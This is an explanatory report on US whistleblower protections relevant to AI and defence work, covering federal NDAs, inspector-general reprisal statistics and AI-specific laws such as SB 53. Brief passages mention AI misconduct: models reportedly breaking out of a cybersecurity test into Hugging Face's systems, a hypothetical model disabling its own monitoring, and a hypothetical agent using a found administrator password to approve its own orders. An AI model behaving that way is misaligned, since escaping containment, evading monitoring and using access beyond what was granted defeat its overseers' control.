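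A footnote in OPM's notice could also mislead employees about the exceptions, because its examples are disclosures to Congress, an IG "or other designated individuals". Civil servants have more freedom than that when the information isn't classified. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), an air marshal had told a reporter that the government was cutting protection on overnight flights. The Supreme Court held that the law did not "specifically" prohibit his disclosure, because the ban came from an agency regulation rather than a statute. So an agency can't remove protection for disclosing an unclassified test report just by writing a rule against sharing it, though separate statutes restrict some military data.

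Limon expects the agreement to cause confusion and discourage lawful disclosures. The consequences of refusing to sign are unsettled. OPM asked the public for suggestions, but NPR reports that a separate draft rule from 2025 suggested dismissal or a ban on future federal jobs. FedManager's *House Democrats Move to Block Federal Worker NDA Restrictions* says the agreement would last for five years after someone leaves the government, while IBTimes UK's *Trump's New NDA Proposal Could Punish Federal Workers Who Speak to Journalists* says it would last indefinitely.

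OPM received more than 30,000 comments on its plan for a governmentwide NDA (Wagner, 2026, *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan*). The agreement still wasn't final in mid-November, when Wagner reported on a House bill to deny OPM the money to finish it (2026, *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*). Virginia Democrats had proposed letting whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplines them for breaking an NDA (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*).

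### Agreements that companies write

The OPM agreement wouldn't apply to contractors, according to IBTimes UK. Their employees usually sign the company's own NDA, and a procurement rule from January 2017 limits what it can contain. A company seeking a federal contract may not make its staff sign an agreement that stops them from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to an agency's investigators, such as an IG's office. It must also tell them that any such restriction they have already signed no longer applies. The government has been rewriting its procurement rules since 2025, so an employee should check which clause is in her company's contract.

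The rule doesn't mention safety, so section 4701 gives more help to an engineer who wants to report a model that is dangerous but honestly described. That section covers dangers, and no employment agreement can waive its protections.

An executive order of 20 November 2026 may make contractors' employees more nervous about talking to Congress. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) explains that contractors must immediately tell the White House and their contracting agency about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged, and could lose contracts if they don't comply. The order doesn't change whistleblower laws or mention employees. But suppose an engineer tells a committee about a failed test, and the committee asks her company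 for the results. The company would have to report the request, and if only she and two colleagues had seen the results, her managers could probably guess who had talked.

OpenAI's old exit agreements show how much pressure a private contract can create. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing employees could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign, though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

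OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting violations to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

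## How often do reprisal complaints succeed, and how independent are the offices that judge them?

Few reprisal complaints end in a finding for the complainant. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General closed nine reprisal investigations between April and September 2025 and substantiated one. Figures from the 2010s suggest the office dismissed most complaints without a full investigation. It still publishes findings against companies and officials, but President Trump removed the inspector general in 2025 without the notice the law requires. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also ordered changes to how the military handles complaints.

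### The latest figures

The most recent detailed account is DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers April to September 2025. The office substantiated a reprisal complaint in one of nine cases (11%). That case involved Honeywell and someone removed from a defence contract. A second substantiated complaint would have doubled the rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 48%.

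The office also closed four restriction cases, which concern attempts to stop a service member from contacting an IG or Congress, and substantiated two. In one, a Navy captain had ordered a lieutenant commander in writing not to communicate with "other entities" on certain matters, without stating an exception for Congress and IGs. Restriction is probably easier to prove than reprisal, because investigators only have to judge whether the superior's words or conduct would deter a reasonable service member, not work out why someone lost a job.

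None of the three findings was against a general, an admiral or a top civil servant. The office did not substantiate reprisal by a lieutenant general, a rear admiral or a senior executive, or restriction by another admiral. These four cases are too few to show that the office is lenient with senior people.

For October 2025 to March 2026, the summary of DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) gives only a combined total of 15 investigations into senior officials' misconduct, reprisal and restriction. At least two of these must have substantiated reprisal, because the office published its Goldbelt and Army War College reports in those months.

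The figures for April to September 2026 may not appear until late January 2027. An IG has until 31 October to give the report to the agency head, who then has 30 days to send it to Congress and 60 more to publish it. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce, found in *Oversight diminished* that agencies took 106 days to publish their reports for the second half of fiscal year 2025, compared with an average of 53 days from 2020 to 2024. The government shutdown in autumn 2025 probably explains some of the delay.

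The law requires these reports to describe instances of retaliation. But the reporting requirements that the DoD OIG lists don't include how many reprisal complaints arrived, how many the office dismissed or how long the investigations took. Those figures come mostly from older sources.

### Two different success rates

The DoD OIG handled 370 reprisal complaints from contractors' employees over roughly three years from mid-2013, according to Federal News Network's tally of the office's figures. It dismissed 322 for lack of evidence, and complainants withdrew another 22. That left 26 for a full investigation, and the office substantiated one.

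The office substantiated about 0.3% of the complaints it handled and about 4% of those it investigated. The second figure is higher because it excludes complaints that ended at intake. The first is more relevant to an engineer deciding whether to file, and the second becomes relevant once investigators accept her case. Neither gives her own chance of success, which depends on her evidence.

| Period | Type of complaint | Received | Fully investigated | Substantiated | Share of received | Share of investigated |
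|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2013 to mid-2016 | Reprisal, contractors' employees | 370 | 26 | 1 | 0.3% | 4% |
| From 2011 to the mid-2010s | Reprisal, civilians and contractors' employees | Over 1,300 | Not given | 7 | About 0.5% | Unknown |
| April to September 2025 | Reprisal, all workers | Not given | 9 | 1 | Unknown | 11% |
| April to September 2025 | Restriction, service members | Not given | 4 | 2 | Unknown | 50% |

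The first two rows overlap. The second comes from testimony to Congress by Mandy Smithberger of the watchdog group POGO.

Many dismissals are poor evidence that the complainant was wrong. POGO reported that the DoD OIG dismissed 91% of complaints from civilians and contractors' employees without investigation in fiscal years 2013 to 2015. The office normally tells ordinary civil servants to go to OSC instead, so a DoD data scientist whose complaint was among those dismissed could still win her case elsewhere.

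That explanation doesn't work for service members, whose complaints do belong with an IG. Smithberger testified that the DoD OIG had dismissed 86% of military cases without a full investigation since promising reforms in 2011. That was more than double the service IGs' rate, although many people consider the service IGs less independent. The gap suggests that moving a case up to the DoD OIG didn't guarantee a fuller investigation. The offices may have received different kinds of complaint, however, so it doesn't prove that the DoD OIG was stricter with similar cases.

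Substantiation rates also leave out settlements, so settled complaints don't count as successes in either column of the table. In fiscal year 2021 the office closed 23 investigations of reprisal and related complaints, according to Whistleblower Network News, and resolved 29 reprisal complaints through mediation. Federal News Network's *New tactics by DoD inspector general mean more whistleblower cases resolved* describes what complainants got from earlier settlements, including lump sums, better working conditions and the removal of negative marks from their records.

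### Delays, and what happens after a finding

Long investigations are an old problem. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Whistleblower Protection* (2017) that the DoD OIG had missed statutory or internal time limits in more than 83% of the civilian and contractor reprisal investigations it closed in fiscal years 2013 to 2015, though the office had been getting faster. The semiannual report gives no comparable recent figure, but very long investigations still happen, such as the 867-day one in the Goldbelt case.

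After a finding, someone else decides whether to act. The DoD OIG's report for April to September 2025 gives the status of four earlier cases:

- Honeywell: the Air Force was still reviewing what to do in August 2025, about four months after the IG's report and well past the 30-day limit for a decision.
- L.C. Industries, a contractor in Mississippi: action was waiting on litigation.
- A reprisal case at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts: a DoD office was reviewing the recommendation.
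- A restriction case in the Georgia Army National Guard: an Army commander closed the matter without acting against the person the IG had found responsible.

None of the four had produced a reported remedy or punishment by the end of September 2025. Three were still open, so some complainants may have received a remedy since. But a complainant who wins at the IG's office should expect another wait, and contractors' employees should keep track of their deadline to sue.

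### What the figures cannot show

Nobody knows how many workers keep quiet. If a new policy frightens people, an office may receive fewer complaints. The share that succeed could even rise, if only workers with the strongest evidence still come forward. A rise in complaints is hard to interpret too, since it could mean more reprisal or more trust in the office.

The figures don't show how many complaints had merit either. An unsubstantiated complaint may be false, or true but hard to prove. Suppose the engineer's manager moved her because of her test report and gave the order by phone. If investigators can't show that he knew about the report, her case will fail at the first stage.

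The figures are even less useful for AI. The DoD OIG doesn't count complaints by technology, so a software tester's complaint would appear in the same totals as those of warehouse staff. The semiannual report also describes an unsubstantiated case only if the accused is senior, meaning roughly a colonel or a high-ranking civil servant. It doesn't describe five of the ten unsubstantiated reprisal and restriction cases from April to September 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those five came from an AI tester.

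The lack of a published AI case is only weak evidence that AI workers don't suffer reprisal. Those who do may not complain, they may settle, or the office may dismiss their complaints at intake.

### The removals of January 2025

The low success rates date from long before 2025, so President Trump's removal of IGs can't have caused them. The removals could still affect how willing the offices are to make findings that embarrass the administration.

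Trump dismissed at least 17 IGs, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs*. Eight of them sued, including Robert Storch of DoD. In September 2025, federal district judge Ana Reyes ruled that the removals were unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the required notice and reasons. But she declined to reinstate the eight, reasoning that he could send the notice and remove them again a month later.

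The ruling shows that the notice requirement gives an IG little protection. If the President ignores it, the IG may win in court and still not get the job back.

More than 70% of the IG posts that need Senate confirmation were also vacant when the Partnership published its analysis, up from 32% when Trump took office. At DoD, Steven Stebbins ran the office as acting IG during 2025, and Platte Moring has since become IG. The President's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut funding for Cabinet departments' OIGs by an average of 12%, which could mean longer waits for complainants.

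The DoD OIG's output has hardly changed so far. It completed 15 investigations of senior officials, reprisal and restriction from October 2024 to March 2025, according to DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), then 16 and 15 in the next two half-years. This is only slightly reassuring. Reprisal investigations can take years, so most of those that ended in 2025 probably began under Storch. The totals also don't count complaints that the office turned away.

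The Goldbelt and Army War College cases involved officials with no obvious political importance. A complaint against a political appointee, or about an AI programme that the Secretary has publicly championed, would be a better test of the office's independence.

### The joint council's money

On 1 October 2025 the White House budget office, under Russell Vought, withheld funding from the IGs' joint council. The council trains investigators and runs a shared website that hosts many offices' reports and complaint forms. The website went offline, along with the sites of several smaller OIGs. The budget office released part of the money in November, after two Republican senators, Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley, had pressed for it. The shared site returned, and by January 2026 it carried the DoD OIG's semiannual report.

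The DoD OIG has its own website and budget, so an engineer at a defence contractor could still have filed a complaint. Someone at a smaller agency might have found a dead link. The episode showed that the White House can disrupt IGs' work without dismissing anyone, but it is not evidence that the outcome of any reprisal case changed.

The council also houses the committee that investigates misconduct by IGs, and that committee was already slow. GAO estimated that only 24% of its cases met all the time limits for opening and review. None of the five investigations GAO examined, which were completed between October 2020 and March 2025, met the 150-day limit. A complainant who thinks an IG mishandled her case for political reasons is therefore unlikely to get a quick answer from the committee.

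### Hegseth's changes to complaint handling

On 30 September 2025 Hegseth told an audience of generals and admirals that the IG process had been "weaponized, putting complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat", as Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025) reported. The same day he signed a memo called *IG Oversight and Reform*, addressed to the secretaries of the military departments. Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) and a letter from House Oversight Democrats describe its main terms:

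- Officials must assess a complaint's credibility within seven working days. According to ABC Audio's *What Hegseth's policy memos say about hazing, harassment in the military* (2025), they must close complaints that aren't credible by then.
- The military departments should "explore the use of artificial intelligence with human oversight" to meet that deadline.
- Investigators must update the accused, the accused's commander and the complainant every 14 days.
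- IG offices must identify and manage people who file several complaints that are frivolous, knowingly false or without credible evidence.
- Investigators may not pursue a complaint filed more than a year after the event unless there is "new compelling evidence".
- An investigation should generally not hold up a service member's promotion or next assignment.

Hegseth's concern about delay is reasonable, because an innocent officer can lose a promotion during a long investigation. Some current and former officials also agreed, in interviews with Reuters, that people use complaints to take revenge. Regular updates would also help complainants, who currently learn very little from the DoD Hotline.

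Critics reply that the changes will deter honest people. AP's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog, advocates say that will silence complaints* reports fears that the changes would close off legitimate ways to complain. Representatives Robert Garcia and Adam Smith, who wrote the House letter, object that the memo doesn't define "frivolous" and that its passage on repeat complainants refers to prosecution for false statements. An Army captain who tests AI and reports faults in three successive versions of a targeting model could easily look like a repeat complainant, and an official who can't follow the test data may think that all three complaints lack credible evidence.

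The seven-day limit is a bigger problem for his warning than for a reprisal complaint. An investigator can compare the dates of a report and a transfer in an afternoon, but judging whether a model mistakes ambulances for troop carriers may take an expert, who must first obtain the footage. The House letter notes that the memo doesn't guarantee that an unfinished assessment won't count against the complainant.

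According to the letter, fortnightly updates to the accused must include the investigation's next steps. Garcia and Smith say this could also lead to retaliation, witness tampering and destroyed evidence. A manager who learns that investigators will request his emails next week could delete them first.

These rules would probably affect service members most, because the memo is addressed to the military departments. An engineer at a contractor is better protected, because section 4701 gives her three years to complain and the Secretary can't shorten that period by memo. The memo's deadlines may also conflict with existing rules for military cases, because the military reprisal statute has its own timetable and DoD's instruction gives the DoD OIG 60 days to review a complaint.

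Accounts differ on which memo restricts anonymous complaints. AP reported that the IG memo requires the office to identify everyone who complains. Garcia and Smith attribute the restriction to a separate memo, issued the same day, on equal opportunity complaints. If they are right, the restriction may not apply to an anonymous tip about unsafe software.

It isn't clear how much of Hegseth's memo DoD has put into effect. Garcia and Smith gave Hegseth until 12 December 2025 to list every change, define the memo's vague terms and say whether it applies to the service IGs. He does not seem to have answered publicly. The DoD OIG told Congress that DoD had not tried to interfere with its independence between April and September 2025, but that period ended on the day Hegseth signed the memo.

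Hegseth also had a personal interest in the office's work, because when he announced the changes it was investigating his handling of classified material, after he had discussed planned air strikes in Yemen on the messaging app Signal. In December 2025 the office reported that he had broken DoD policy and created a risk to the operation and to US troops. Hegseth called the report an exoneration. The report is the best evidence so far that the office could still criticise the Secretary, since it appeared two months after the memo, under an acting IG. But senior members of Congress had requested that investigation and it drew national attention, advantages that a complaint from an unknown software tester does not have.

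### The Reuveni complaint

In March 2026 Erez Reuveni, a former Justice Department lawyer, complained that the department's OIG had not investigated his whistleblower allegations. He had lost his job in April 2025 after acknowledging in court that officials had deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia by mistake. That June he alleged that senior department officials had been prepared to defy court orders on deportations. The department's leaders rejected his account as false, and Emil Bove, the official he mainly accused, denied advising anyone to disobey a court.

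If he is right, a detailed and widely reported disclosure from an experienced lawyer did not lead to an investigation within nine months. That would discourage an AI tester with a less famous case. But the office neither confirms nor denies investigations, so outsiders can't easily check his claim, and inaction alone wouldn't show that anyone had pressured the IG.

The law may also explain the IG's inaction. Under the Inspector General Act, if an allegation concerns how the Justice Department's lawyers litigate or give legal advice, the department's IG must refer it to the Office of Professional Responsibility, which reports to the Attorney General. Much of what Reuveni alleged seems to fit that description. The restriction makes the IG's inaction easier to excuse, but it would leave his allegations with a less independent office. DoD's IG has no equivalent restriction for engineers.

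## What do AI-specific whistleblower laws add?

AI-specific whistleblower laws mainly add protection for employees of private AI companies who report a serious danger when no law has been broken. California has had such a law since January 2026, but it protects only certain safety staff for this kind of report. A broader federal bill was still pending in November 2026, and neither it nor the California law would protect federal employees.

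### The gap in the older laws

Suppose an engineer works for an AI lab that has no government contract or grant. She finds that its new model gives users real help in making a dangerous virus, and the lab plans to release it anyway. If no federal law forbids the release and nobody has deceived investors, the older federal statutes probably don't protect her, so the lab could fire her for warning a Member of Congress.

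In an open letter in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The Institute for Law and AI, a research group, quotes this argument and says the letter and the row over OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers to write a new law.

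In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. They think it's unclear whether current law would have protected her.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

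Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to close the gap in May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. A companion bill is before the House. The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would forbid retaliation against current and former employees and independent contractors who report either of two things.

An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An unsecured server holding a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) would qualify.

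The other is an "AI violation", which includes any violation of federal law that is related to AI or committed while developing, deploying or using it. It also includes a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The worker only needs to reasonably believe that she is reporting one of these things.

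The second part covers a company's failure to respond to a danger, though supporters usually describe it as protecting reports of the danger itself. If the engineer tells her supervisor about the virus problem an hour after finding it, her report might not be protected, because the lab has hardly had time to respond. A court might read the bill less strictly, since it also protects reports to supervisors, which people often make first. She would still be wise to say what the lab has done about the danger, or to report again if it does nothing.

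The bill defines "employer" broadly enough to include both an AI lab and a hospital that uses AI to read scans. A worker can report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency or Congress. Within the company, she can tell her supervisor or someone she reasonably believes can deal with the misconduct. The bill doesn't list journalists or the public among those she can report to.

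A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that this follows the procedure in older laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If the department didn't make a final decision within 180 days, and the worker hadn't caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with double back pay, interest, damages and her legal costs. No employment contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

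The bill's deadlines could mislead workers. A worker would have to sue within six years of the retaliation and within three years of learning the relevant facts, but a complaint to the Labor Department would follow the procedure of an aviation safety law, which allows only 90 days. Someone who waits a year because she has heard that the limit is six years might lose the chance to do either.

### Has Congress passed it?

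Congress had not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by early November 2026. Twenty-two groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee handles the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Senator Grassley's office. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). That procedure is fast, but one senator can block it, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains in an account of other bills that failed that week.

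In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, tried another route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorization act. Congress was still working on the act on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and it wasn't clear whether the final version would include the whistleblower protections.

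Broader AI bills are also moving slowly. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft released in June, included whistleblower protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft was then split up and that none of the pieces had reached the House floor by mid-September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of September. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

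### California's SB 53

California's law applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It most strongly protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* lists examples of these incidents, such as death or injury caused by loss of control over a model.

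Under the text FindLaw reproduces, a covered employee can report a danger to public health or safety even if the developer has broken no law. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and come from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the things the law lists, such as evading the control of its developer or user.

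Other employees are protected only when they report violations of SB 53 itself, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Those violations can include a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, as Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts protected a wider group for reporting danger.

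Suppose an engineer at an AI lab, whose job is to make a model faster, notices that the model has been disabling its own monitoring. SB 53 could protect a colleague on the safety team who reported the danger, but it might not protect the engineer.

A covered employee can report a problem to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. The DoD OIG would presumably count as a federal authority. A developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent these reports.

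Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, and give them monthly updates on any investigation. That is more than the DoD Hotline tells most complainants, although the company is investigating itself. Every quarter, the company must send summaries to its officers and directors, except any the report accuses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, a court order and lawyers' fees.

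### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 are laws on frontier AI safety, but it is less clear what they add for whistleblowers. Workers in these states may have less need for a special AI provision, because their general whistleblower laws already protect some reports of substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whatever the technology. Illinois added this protection in 2025. The engineer who found the virus problem would therefore have a better chance in New York than under federal law, even if she had no responsibility for safety.

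Congress could change whistleblower protections for workers in all three states. The June House draft would have imposed a three-year override of state laws on how companies build AI models. In a December 2025 letter, a coalition including Transparency International U.S. (2025) warned that overriding state AI laws would remove whistleblower protections. By November, according to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the draft's frontier safety bill to override only state laws that are less strict.

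### One warning under each law

Suppose a San Francisco lab supplies DoD with an AI agent that orders spare parts for helicopters. An engineer at the lab reads the logs of 200 test runs and finds that in nine of them, the agent approved its own orders using an administrator's password it had found in a file. DoD plans to connect the agent to the live supply system in three weeks. The engineer's supervisor tells her to drop the subject, so she reports the problem to the DoD OIG, and the lab fires her.

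She has a good case under section 4701, the contractor law. An IG is an authorised recipient, and the fault plainly affects a service to DoD. If the lab ignored clear evidence, she can allege gross mismanagement of the contract. If the wrong parts could make a helicopter crash, she can also allege danger. But the lab might argue that its agreement with DoD isn't a "contract". The law also wouldn't apply if she had been working for an intelligence agency.

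The federal AI bill would avoid both problems, because it doesn't require a contract and has no exception for intelligence work. An engineer at an intelligence contractor could take her case to a jury, which she can't do now, though the government might ask a judge to dismiss it to protect state secrets. The bill also covers dangers to national security, so she could argue that the agent might leave a unit without working helicopters. Her supervisor's reply would help show that the lab had failed to respond.

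She probably couldn't call the fault an AI security vulnerability, because nobody could use it to steal the model. That would change if the password also let the agent copy its own weights to an outside server.

SB 53 would help her least. Even if she is a covered employee, bad orders for spare parts are unlikely to kill 50 people in one incident. The definition of catastrophic risk that FindLaw reproduces also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The lab could argue that this exclusion covers DoD's use of the agent. She could reply that the government did not authorise the agent to approve its own orders. She would have a stronger claim if the lab had also broken SB 53, for example by publishing a false account of how it manages catastrophic risks.

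| | Section 4701 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger | Employees of DoD and NASA contractors and grantees | Employees and independent contractors of most private employers | Safety-risk staff at frontier developers |
| What danger | Substantial and specific, to public health or safety | The same or to national security, if the employer doesn't respond properly | Specific and substantial, from a catastrophic risk |
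| Does an ordinary supervisor count as a recipient? | Only if responsible for dealing with misconduct | Yes | Yes |
| First step after retaliation | Complain to an IG | Complain to the Department of Labor | Sue |
| Right to sue if the first office rejects the complaint | Yes | Apparently only an appeal, if the decision comes within 180 days | Not applicable |

Section 4701 would still be useful to her if the bill passed. She would have three years to complain to the IG but perhaps only 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, and she could lose the chance of a jury trial if the department quickly ruled against her.

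None of these laws would help a DoD civilian who found the same fault. SB 53 covers employees of frontier developers, and the federal bill doesn't mention government employers. A court would be unlikely to let a civil servant sue the government under a law that doesn't expressly allow it. The Veterans Affairs employee in Maine failed when he tried to do so under the False Claims Act. The DoD civilian would still have to go through OSC and the MSPB, and an Army captain through an IG.

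### The resignations of 2026

Some AI workers have objected to military work by resigning. When Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI in March, she wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had "deserved more deliberation than they got". According to NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, she objected mainly to the process, because she thought OpenAI had announced its agreement with DoD before defining the limits on what DoD could do. OpenAI replied that the agreement made clear its red lines of "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons".

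Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from Google DeepMind in October. She had joined in 2023 and worked on AI for electricity grids. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries turned her against the company. Google announced a classified AI contract with DoD in April, and she stopped working the next day, using sick leave and holiday.

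Liguori also told the BBC that colleagues were "scared of retaliation", according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google denied that staff had no safe way to raise concerns, and said it had dedicated reporting channels and strict policies against retaliation. Google's contract with DoD allows the department to use its models for "any lawful government purpose", with restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had resigned earlier that month, said that Google seemed to have no right to veto how DoD used the models.

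These accounts don't show that either company punished Kalinowski or Liguori. Resigning isn't a protected disclosure, and a worker who leaves by choice usually has no employer action to complain about, unless the employer made her job so intolerable that a reasonable person would have quit.

The US laws that cover company employees generally wouldn't protect either woman for speaking to the press. Section 4701, SB 53 and the federal AI bill all list who can receive a protected report, and journalists aren't included. Civil servants have more freedom to speak to the press if the information isn't secret. An employee who plans to resign over a specific danger would do better to report it to a listed recipient first, while she is still employed and has access to the logs.

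Liguori's situation was different again because she worked in London. UK employment law protects some whistleblowing disclosures to the press under strict conditions. US courts presume that American statutes don't apply abroad unless Congress has indicated otherwise, so the federal AI bill might not cover someone in her position.

### Should AI have its own whistleblower law?

Supporters argue that Congress usually acts too late. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it passed Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron collapsed and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. They think lawmakers already have enough evidence of how AI companies keep staff quiet.

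They also describe a dismissal whose cause is disputed. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under the federal bill, if she could show that a protected report had contributed to her dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI.

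OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* acknowledges that companies have a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets, but still argues that Congress should pass the bill. Limiting reports to officials and people inside the company reduces the risk of exposing those secrets. Federal trade secret law already gives immunity to people who confidentially tell the government about a suspected violation of law. It doesn't clearly cover people who report a danger that breaks no law, so the bill would be most useful where the company's trade secret objection is strongest.

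A better objection is that protection shouldn't depend on the technology. Suppose two engineers at a company with no government contract find equally dangerous faults in a crane. One fault is in a model that recognises people, and the other is in ordinary code that releases the load. Only the first engineer could clearly use the new law. A general federal rule like New York's would treat them alike, but it would affect far more employers and could be harder to pass.

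Congress could also improve the existing contractor laws, which apply to every technology. The Senate has considered one such bill, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025. This approach would suit many defence workers, but it wouldn't cover workers at a lab that takes no government money.

Some of the bill's supporters think it is too narrow. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said in Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* that he could see no real downside, except perhaps that "it doesn't go far enough". In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want the bill to cover outside evaluators hired to test frontier models, and employees who report violations of state AI laws. The gap for evaluators is serious. If a lab cancels a testing firm's contract because one of the firm's employees reported a danger, that employee may have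 no claim, because the lab never paid her directly.

Like the contractor law, the bill wouldn't require anyone to examine the model, so the engineer could win double back pay while DoD kept using the agent that approves its own orders.
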